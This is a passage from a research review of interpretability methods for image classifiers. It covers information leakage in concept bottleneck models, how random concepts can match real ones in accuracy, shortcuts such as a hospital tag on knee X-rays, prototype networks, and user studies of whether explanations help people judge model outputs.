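The two users who reviewed each model didn't always agree on what to remove. For PIP-Net, their choices agreed 97.9% of the time on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs, but for the post-hoc CBMs, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Users could only reject a concept for the whole task, not for just one class.

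The post-hoc CBMs in this study could reveal their shortcuts because the researchers had included words such as "beach", "forest" and "bedroom" in the list of possible concepts and told participants that some candidates might be spurious. PIP-Net doesn't need such a list because it can show a patch of background that nobody has named. If the engineer's CBM has only medical concepts and its "bone spur" score responds to the hospital tag, she has no "tag" concept to remove, and removing "bone spur" would discard the medical evidence along with the shortcut.

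## Do the concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names say?

People interpret the numbers that a CBM's label predictor receives by the concept names attached to them. The explanation is misleading if a number carries information that its name doesn't describe and the label predictor uses that information, as can happen when a "bone spur" score responds to the hospital tag.

Suppose a knee model has a single concept, bone spurs, and every knee in the data has them. The network gives half the X-rays a score of 0.91 and the other half 0.97. A radiologist would read both scores as "present", which is correct. The label predictor uses this formula for severe arthritis:

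score = 100 × (spur − 0.94)

A spur score of 0.97 gives a logit of 3, or a probability of about 95%, while a score of 0.91 gives −3, or about 5%. If the X-rays with the hospital tag are the ones that get 0.97, the spur score encodes the tag. The model still has perfect concept accuracy, and its explanation for every patient is "bone spurs present".

This is leakage, meaning that a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name stands for. An intervention can expose it. If a radiologist confirms the spurs by setting the score to 1, the formula gives 6 and the probability rises to 99.8%, even for patients with mild arthritis, so entering the correct value makes their predictions worse.

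### How researchers discovered leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained knee models with only one concept each. A single concept provides fairly little information about the overall grade, so these models should have predicted it badly. The table shows their typical error, measured in grades, with the range across ten concepts.

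| Source of the prediction | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint models predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than the true value of that concept allows, so its score must have contained a lot of other information about the grade. The independent and sequential models, whose concept networks never learn from the grade, stayed close to the true concepts. This suggested that separate training prevents leakage.

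Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept's score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. They trained a sequential concept bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, so a label predictor that knew only the true values would be right 50% of the time. The label predictor that used the network's concept scores was right 69% of the time.

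The network had never been given an image of a 4 or a 5, so its scores for those digits could hardly have indicated whether either was present. But the scores still varied slightly with differences between the images. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

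Mahinpei and colleagues also tried other remedies. In one artificial task, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true. Knowing only two of the concepts is enough for an AUC of 0.875, but a joint CBM with only those two reached 0.999 because their scores also carried information about the third. The team then added an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it and sometimes picked up information about the named concepts instead. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated representations can still depend on each other.

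Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would destroy the code in the knee example, since 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the label, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Rounding works less well when there are many concepts. Knowing which side of one random line on a map a town is on tells you little about its location, but knowing this for fifty random lines narrows it down a great deal. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

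A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, though they caution that saliency methods may be unsuited to checking this. Later work, which also used saliency maps, found similar patterns. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different bird concepts often share nearly the same map. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found the same for chest X-rays when every image in a class had the same concept labels.

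A network may score a wing concept without using the wing in the image. A likely cause is that all images of a species share the same concept labels, so the network can recognize the species from any part of the bird and infer all the concepts from that. Labelling each image separately should make the network more likely to use the wing.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers now measure leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if A settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. Let C₁ be the true value of a concept, Ĉ₁ the model's score for it, C₂ the true value of another concept, and Y the label. There are two kinds of leakage:

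- **Concepts-task leakage:** I(Ĉ₁; Y) > I(C₁; Y). The score says more about the label than the real concept does.
- **Interconcept leakage:** I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂). The score says more about another concept than the real concept does.

In the example with scores of 0.91 and 0.97, every knee has spurs, so the true concept carries zero bits of information about the grade. If half the patients have severe arthritis and the score separates them perfectly from the rest, the score carries one bit, all of it leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage similarly, as the information about the label that the exact scores add once the yes-or-no values are known, which is also one bit here.

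Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed scores for the two kinds of leakage. They consider a model's behaviour under intervention the only robust indicator of whether it is interpretable, and report that their scores predict this behaviour strongly, and better than earlier measures. They also found interconcept leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers and allow concepts-task leakage by design. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed another leakage measure for such lists and tested it on artificial data.

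The engineer can use these measures to check whether interventions on her model may not work as expected, but not to determine whether the leaked information is a shortcut. The measures can also fail to detect a shortcut at all. Suppose the hospital tag appears on exactly those knees that have bone spurs, and the network outputs 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise. Its output then equals the true concept value on every X-ray in the data, so there is no leakage. But the network will miss bone spurs at a hospital without the tag.

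### Why meaningless concepts can score well

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model computes its concept scores from the activations of an already trained network. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) explains how such a model can be accurate even if its concepts are random.

Suppose the network has two activations, which are 2 and 1 for some X-ray. Someone picks the random directions (1, 2) and (3, −1) and names the resulting scores "bone spurs" and "narrowing":

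"bone spurs" = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4

"narrowing" = 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5

The names are arbitrary, but the two scores are enough to work out the original activations:

first activation = (4 + 2 × 5) / 7 = 2

second activation = (3 × 4 − 5) / 7 = 1

If the original network grades the knee by subtracting the second activation from the first, a label predictor can get exactly the same result from the scores:

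(3 × "narrowing" − 2 × "bone spurs") / 7 = (15 − 8) / 7 = 1

The label predictor uses these weights only to undo the random projection, but a person reading them would wrongly conclude that bone spurs count against severe arthritis.

Real networks usually have many more activations than a bottleneck has concepts, which might seem to rule this out. But activations tend to vary together, so a smaller number of underlying quantities may determine all of them. Schmalwasser and colleagues give an exact construction for the simplest case:

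1. Assume the activations are a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix.
2. Compute K meaningless concept scores, c = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of random numbers and σ is a reversible function.
3. If K is at least m, recover z = (PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c). Here σ⁻¹ reverses σ, and (PU)⁺ is a matrix that reverses multiplication by PU.
4. Compute a = Uz and apply the original network's final layer.

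The number of concepts therefore only has to reach m, which may be much smaller than the number of activations. The assumption in step 1 is strict, but if the activations instead lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, enough random projections still roughly preserve the distances between them, and a flexible label predictor may be able to recover the activations.

The experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the original network. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random ones. A post-hoc CBM's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that its concepts mean anything.

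Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent CBMs make the problem worse by computing the concept scores with one linear formula and the label from those scores with another. Two linear formulas in a row amount to one, so the model can behave as if the concepts weren't there. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, such models were right more than 85% of the time whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

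The proposed remedy is to add a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concept scores. With random strings, accuracy then fell by about 25 points. This makes the choice of concepts matter, but the model was still right about 60% of the time with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. They use a model that matches images with text to find the 100 concepts closest to each image, then measure the entropy of the matches, which is higher when the image matches many concepts about equally well, up to a maximum of about 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. But on birds, the experts' list scored 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49, so the check may not clearly separate a good specialized list from an irrelevant one.

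### Limiting the number of concepts

A label predictor usually needs many concept scores at once to rebuild a network's activations. One that uses only a few concepts for each prediction is less able to do so, and its explanations are also easier to read.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric called the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a chosen share of the total, here 95%, averaged over images and classes. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the largest two make up 90% of the total and the largest three make up 96%, so the count is 3.

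Their own model, the Mechanistic CBM, takes its concepts from the network it is meant to explain. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the network's activations. For each feature, GPT-4.1 looks at ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, names the concept, and then labels up to about 1,000 images for it. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels, then a linear label predictor with few non-zero weights. The table compares the model's accuracy at an NCC of 5 with that of the original network and the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues.

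| | Original network | Mechanistic CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Without this limit, the label-free model's accuracy on birds and ImageNet was much closer to the original network's. Its lower accuracy with the limit suggests that it relied heavily on many smaller contributions, which a person reading only the main reasons would miss.

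De Santis and colleagues then replaced the concept names with random words, starting with VLG-CBM. This earlier method uses an object detector to find concepts in the training images, but looks for each concept only in classes that a language model has linked to it. With random words, it matched the original network's accuracy on birds at an NCC of only about 1.5. The limit on concepts did not prevent this because the concept labels already revealed the species. For example, if software marks "striped breast" as present only in pictures of one species, that label identifies the species regardless of what the concept is called.

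Accuracy with random words dropped substantially when the detector had to look for every concept in every class. In the Mechanistic CBM, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts contributed to a prediction, but only about as well when ten or more did.

The NCC therefore reduces leakage without eliminating it. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this and note that random words still do much better than chance. They also say that no systematic way yet exists to check whether a CBM has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

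### Shifted examples and biased labels

A post-hoc CBM can learn even sensible concepts wrongly. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model will classify. This definition concerns only the concept scores, so a layer can be unfaithful without leakage or have leakage while being faithful.

One test used artificial pictures of shapes with different colours and textures, where the true concepts are known. The pictures fell into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". The test measured each model's accuracy with a label predictor trained on the model's own concept scores, and again with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should classify the pictures accurately.

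| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained label predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples like the task's images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

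Guessing would give about 3% in the last two columns. The trained label predictors were almost perfect in every case, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed any of the failures.

In the second row, the model learned concepts such as "striped" from pictures that looked nothing like the shapes in the task. It recognized the concepts 98% of the time in new pictures of the same kind, but much less often in the shapes. To predict this failure, the researchers train a classifier to tell the concept examples from the task's images. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the two sets as

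2 × (1 − 2ε)

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. In their experiments, this number had a correlation of more than 0.9 with how badly the concepts transferred. It also requires no concept labels for the task's images.

The check matters if the engineer trains her bone spur detector on X-rays from hospitals that don't use the tag. If those hospitals use different equipment, their X-rays may look so different that the detector fails on hers. She would need X-rays that lack the tag but otherwise resemble her own.

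The remaining rows concern errors in the labels. A quarter of the labels could be wrong with little effect, as long as the errors were random. For a linear concept layer, the condition is that

average of (given label − true label) × activation = 0

for every activation. Random errors roughly cancel out. But if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors coincide with the activations for water, and the concept layer learns that water is part of what "boat" means.

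A model trained on labels from Grounding DINO, the object detector in VLG-CBM, had 85% concept accuracy, but the correct rule almost never worked. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that predicts "absent" too often can still have high average accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues think the detector performed poorly because it was trained on natural images, while the test used geometric shapes on a white background. The failure might be less severe on ordinary photographs.

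They suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks slightly ahead with the lowest correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet the correct rule did worst with Grounding DINO's labels. The correlation is useful for diagnosing a problem, but these results give little reason to choose a labelling model by it alone.

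### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, mainly because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list of animal features leaves out scales, a model that uses only the listed features will have trouble recognizing reptiles. Experts can't label everything, or even know in advance which concepts a task will need. When the list is incomplete, a model without leakage must ignore useful information in the image.

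He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, C the true concepts, and R the residual, the part of the model's representation that an intervention leaves alone. The residual must contain whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The information about each concept must also sit in the part that an intervention replaces, so that correcting the concept has the right effect.

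To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalizes any label error remaining after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. The label predictor can then rely on the concept values being correct, and the residual supplies only the information they lack. He suggests that networks learn this split because it is simpler than storing the same concept information in two places.

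A test of the idea on birds used only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a leaky model that had 22 concept units and another 500 units without labels.

| | Leaky model | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model was far more accurate and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also did better when the simulated expert corrected its concepts. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 units, nearly as many as the lists from two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01.

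These results disprove the common claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, though Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that leakage is always harmless. When the list of concepts was incomplete, some leaky models in his experiments hardly responded to interventions without the extra term. He also asks critics to say what they mean by "less interpretable", since the leaky model does well on the measures they normally use. For many users, a partial explanation of a model that is right 73% of the time is more useful than a complete explanation of one that is right 48%.

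But his comparison of the largest weights leaves out the combined contribution of the 500 unlabelled units. Many small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the gap of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that these units matter a lot. Counting how many of the 522 units it takes to make up 95% of a prediction, as De Santis and colleagues do for concepts, would show this more directly.

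He also says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. This seems wrong if the model uses only the listed concepts. Those concepts then completely determine its prediction, even when it is wrong, though they can't fully explain the true label.

### Would benign leakage include the hospital tag?

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect deep networks in general. He is right that an ordinary network could also use the hospital tag, so a leaky CBM need not be worse than a black box in this respect. But the engineer wants to know whether she could detect the shortcut from the CBM's concepts.

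Suppose her model has 500 unlabelled units, each of which equals 1 if the X-ray has the tag and 0 otherwise:

score = 1.5 × spur + 2.0 × narrowing + 0.006 × (sum of the 500 units) − 3.5

Each unit has a tiny weight, but together they add 3 to the score whenever the tag is present. For a patient with scores of 0.1 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, the tag raises the predicted probability of severe arthritis from 5% to 51%.

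This model could do well on every measure in the defence. Its concept scores can be accurate, and correcting them moves the prediction in the right direction. The two medical concepts have by far the largest weights. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the tag also improves the model's accuracy.

The leakage fits the definition of benign because the residual has to contain everything in the image, beyond the concepts, that helps predict the label. In the engineer's data, this includes the tag. "Benign" therefore means only that the leakage preserves accuracy and interventions on data like the training data, even if the leaked information has no meaningful connection to the task.

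This becomes a problem when the data change. At a hospital without the tag, a patient with definite spurs and narrowing gets a score of 0, which means a probability of 50%, even after a radiologist has set both concepts to 1. With the tag, the same patient would get 95%. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in leading concept-based models: when an image differed from the training data, leakage kept interventions from improving accuracy as much as they should. They introduced a new model, MixCEM, to address this.

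Keeping the leaked information in separate units has one advantage for the engineer, who can set all 500 units to their average values, see which predictions change most, and inspect those X-rays. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest that if exact scores in an ordinary CBM predict the label better than yes-or-no values do, the list of concepts may be inadequate, and experts can look for better ones. Such a test might lead the engineer to the tag or to a real sign of arthritis missing from the list, though she would still need a radiologist to tell her which it was.

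### Showing pictures instead of names

Prototype networks explain their predictions by matching parts of images ("this looks like that") instead of naming concepts. But the network measures similarity between activations, so the parts it matches may not look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet, a well-known prototype network, can score image parts as similar when people see no resemblance. By adding noise too faint for people to notice, they could make the network match parts of birds that look nothing alike. Ordinary JPEG compression could also distort its similarity scores. A hospital's image-processing software might have a similar effect on X-rays, and a radiologist who sees only two pictures of a joint and a similarity score might not be able to tell.

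Later designs try to narrow this gap. Nauta and colleagues (2021) developed a method for identifying whether a match depends on features such as colour, texture or shape. PIP-Net, introduced by Nauta and another team in 2023, learns to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of an image patch, so small changes in colour or position should matter less.

These repairs make it more likely that the parts a network matches also look similar to people, but they don't make those parts relevant. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments, for example, PIP-Net still relied partly on indoor and outdoor backgrounds.

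## Do these explanations help people make better judgements?

A faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the person who reads it. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist the engineer's grading model along with explanations of its grades. Researchers could measure four different outcomes:

- She may like the explanations, trust the model more, or feel that she understands it.
- She may be able to predict which grade the model will give a new X-ray.
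- She may notice when the model's grade is wrong.
- She may grade more knees correctly with the model's help than without it.

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. Liking is the weakest evidence of the four. For example, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that three kinds of post-hoc explanation all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicts patients' risk, which is good only if that trust is warranted.

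### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs on 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

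One group of people worked alone, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. The table shows how often people were right.

| | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
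| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. However, neither version was significantly better than the label alone, so these results do not show that the concepts helped more than the label. Much of the gain may have come simply from a second opinion that was right 80% of the time.

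Explanations should be most valuable when the model is wrong. For emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People who could edit the concepts had the same information but did not do significantly better than the label-only group, so this result needs replication.

None of the differences between groups was significant for sparrows that the model misclassified. The published averages imply that people without support got roughly 70% of these birds right, compared with 50% to 60% in the three groups with support. The concepts seem to have helped mainly on birds that the model classified correctly. People with concepts were right about 90% of the time on those birds, compared with 85% for the label-only group and 74% for people without support, but their advantage over the label-only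 group was not significant.

People were more likely to edit concepts that the model had got wrong. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and on emails, 22% and 9%. They still left at least two-thirds of the model's concept errors uncorrected. Some of the email "errors" may have been matters of opinion, because two of the researchers, labelling the concepts independently, agreed on only 74% of the email labels, compared with 90% for birds.

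Accuracy on birds was 88% when people edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. On emails, editing made no significant difference (82% and 83%).

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). This is the study's main evidence that a CBM can help people more than a label alone, but the exclusion means the groups compared are no longer random. People who edit concepts may be more careful in general, and the researchers had no equivalent way to remove less careful people from the label-only group.

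The researchers acknowledge this problem but doubt that it fully explains the result, because leaving out the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their detailed results make this argument less convincing. Leaving these people out raised the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to the label alone, from about 1.15 to 1.4 times on emails and from 1.4 to 1.9 times on birds. So the people who edited concepts also did better on emails, where editing itself had no measurable benefit, and self-selection would produce this pattern.

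The bird study also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed had no support from the model. The people who remained in the unsupported group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate the benefit of support.

Concepts did not increase people's overall trust in the model. People who edited the concepts were less likely than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, which may be a sensible reaction to seeing its mistakes.

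Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. The first two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from comparing two tasks that differed in many other ways. The study did not compare a CBM with post-hoc explanations, and it had no planted shortcut like those in the 200-person dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues.

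### Transparent models and missed errors

Showing people how a model works can also make its errors harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model. Some people saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The two versions almost always made the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

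People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst, worse even than people who saw none. But for ordinary apartments, people did not follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients significantly more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions.

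The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by an implausible $700,000. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who didn't. The table shows the results of each experiment.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
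|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Corrected the error less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Corrected the error less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Corrected the error less (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

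In the first two experiments, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice the odd combination of rooms. Another possible cause is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who saw the coefficients could guess the inflated figure more accurately. But the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which skipped this step, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning's effect fits the overload theory, but a message that tells people exactly what to look at might close the gap whatever its cause.

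The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to choose the unusual apartments. The engineer is in a similar position when she studies a model before the hospital uses it, while a radiologist with a queue of patients is more like the participants. A glass-box model could therefore help the engineer find a fault but make the radiologist less likely to notice its effect on a particular patient.

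These experiments compared a visible model with a hidden one and included no post-hoc explanations. They also tested only laypeople and one kind of model. The coefficients may have distracted people more than the concepts in the sparrow study did, because a concept such as "striped chest" directs attention to the bird rather than the model.

### How much can people take in?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can use. They gave 125 people photographs of scenes and asked them to mark which concepts, such as "bed" or "sink", were present. Software combined the answers into scores for four kinds of scene, and people then chose the kind they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each kind of scene. The prediction rates for concepts in the table are calculated as if people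 chose the kind of scene with the highest score.

| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognized | Median time per image | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the model's actual answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors with concepts came from people misjudging what was in the picture. A CBM detects the concepts itself, but a radiologist checking its work also has to judge which concepts are present in the image.

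Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for this limit is mostly about preference, as 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Participants made predictions about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8 but took more than twice as long, which is a good reason to prefer short lists. The study didn't test predictions with more than 32 concepts. Many CBMs use more than 32 concepts, including the bird models with 112. The study compared forms of explanation, so it can't show whether people do better with built-in or post-hoc ones.

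Form matters for other kinds of explanation too. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people predicted a model's decisions about wine and mushrooms from decision rules, feature weights or both. Their predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but weights did not show this effect. People were also worse at working out how to change a decision than at predicting one. This study did not compare built-in with post-hoc explanations either.

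### A direct comparison with heatmaps and prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches directly. It tested four methods on photographs of birds, with 50 people for each method and task. Grad-CAM produces a post-hoc heatmap, while the other three methods build the explanation into the model. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and its heatmap shows that evidence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks, and ProtoTree arranges its comparisons in a decision tree.

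In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
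| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct species when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations made people more trusting or whether people tend to accept predictions anyway.

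People choosing among four species did best with Grad-CAM when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM, about the same as guessing, compared with 32.0% with BagNet.

The comparison between Grad-CAM and BagNet is the most informative because both present their explanations as heatmaps. Neither was consistently better. On birds, people accepted more wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, but on everyday photographs they accepted more with BagNet (64.4% compared with 55.2%). The two methods explained different networks, which may account for some of the differences.

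BagNet's results show that people can have trouble using an explanation even when it is part of the model's computation. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so people could in principle read its prediction from the four maps. When BagNet was right, they identified its prediction only 50.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Grad-CAM.

ProtoTree's scores for how similar two image parts were had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.06). Participants did understand decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the networks' activation values and grouped prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. HIVE may therefore have underestimated the prototype methods, although Kim and colleagues say they simplified the displays because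 the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

The explanations did little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, but participants still liked having them. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that these explanations can help users distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. When people were shown Grad-CAM explanations for bird images, they accepted 72% of correct predictions and 67% of wrong ones, which offers little support for this claim. Results may be better with other methods or better-informed users.

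### Do people need the explanation to be faithful?

If built-in explanations are more faithful, they should help people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether correctness helps by asking 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and the data were artificial so that people could not rely on what they already knew. People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

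A post-hoc explanation with a few errors might therefore help people predict a model's behaviour almost as well as a perfect built-in one, though an inconclusive difference doesn't prove the two are equally helpful. The study varied the correctness of explanations directly and did not compare actual built-in and post-hoc methods.

People can make better decisions with explanations that contain no information about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to recognize deceptive texts. Showing them similar examples or LIME heatmaps improved their decisions, but so did showing them heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The experiment did not include a built-in explanation.

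### Studies with clinicians

Domain experts might use explanations better than laypeople because they can check a concept against their own knowledge. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. A CBM that was right about 70% of these images gave a second opinion. All the clinicians could see and change its concepts, and some also had saliency maps.

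The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. Those with saliency maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with so few people the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The seven who changed concepts did not do significantly better than the five who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). The study had no group that worked alone or saw only the label, so it can't show whether the concepts helped. It tested adding post-hoc maps to a built-in explanation rather than comparing the two.

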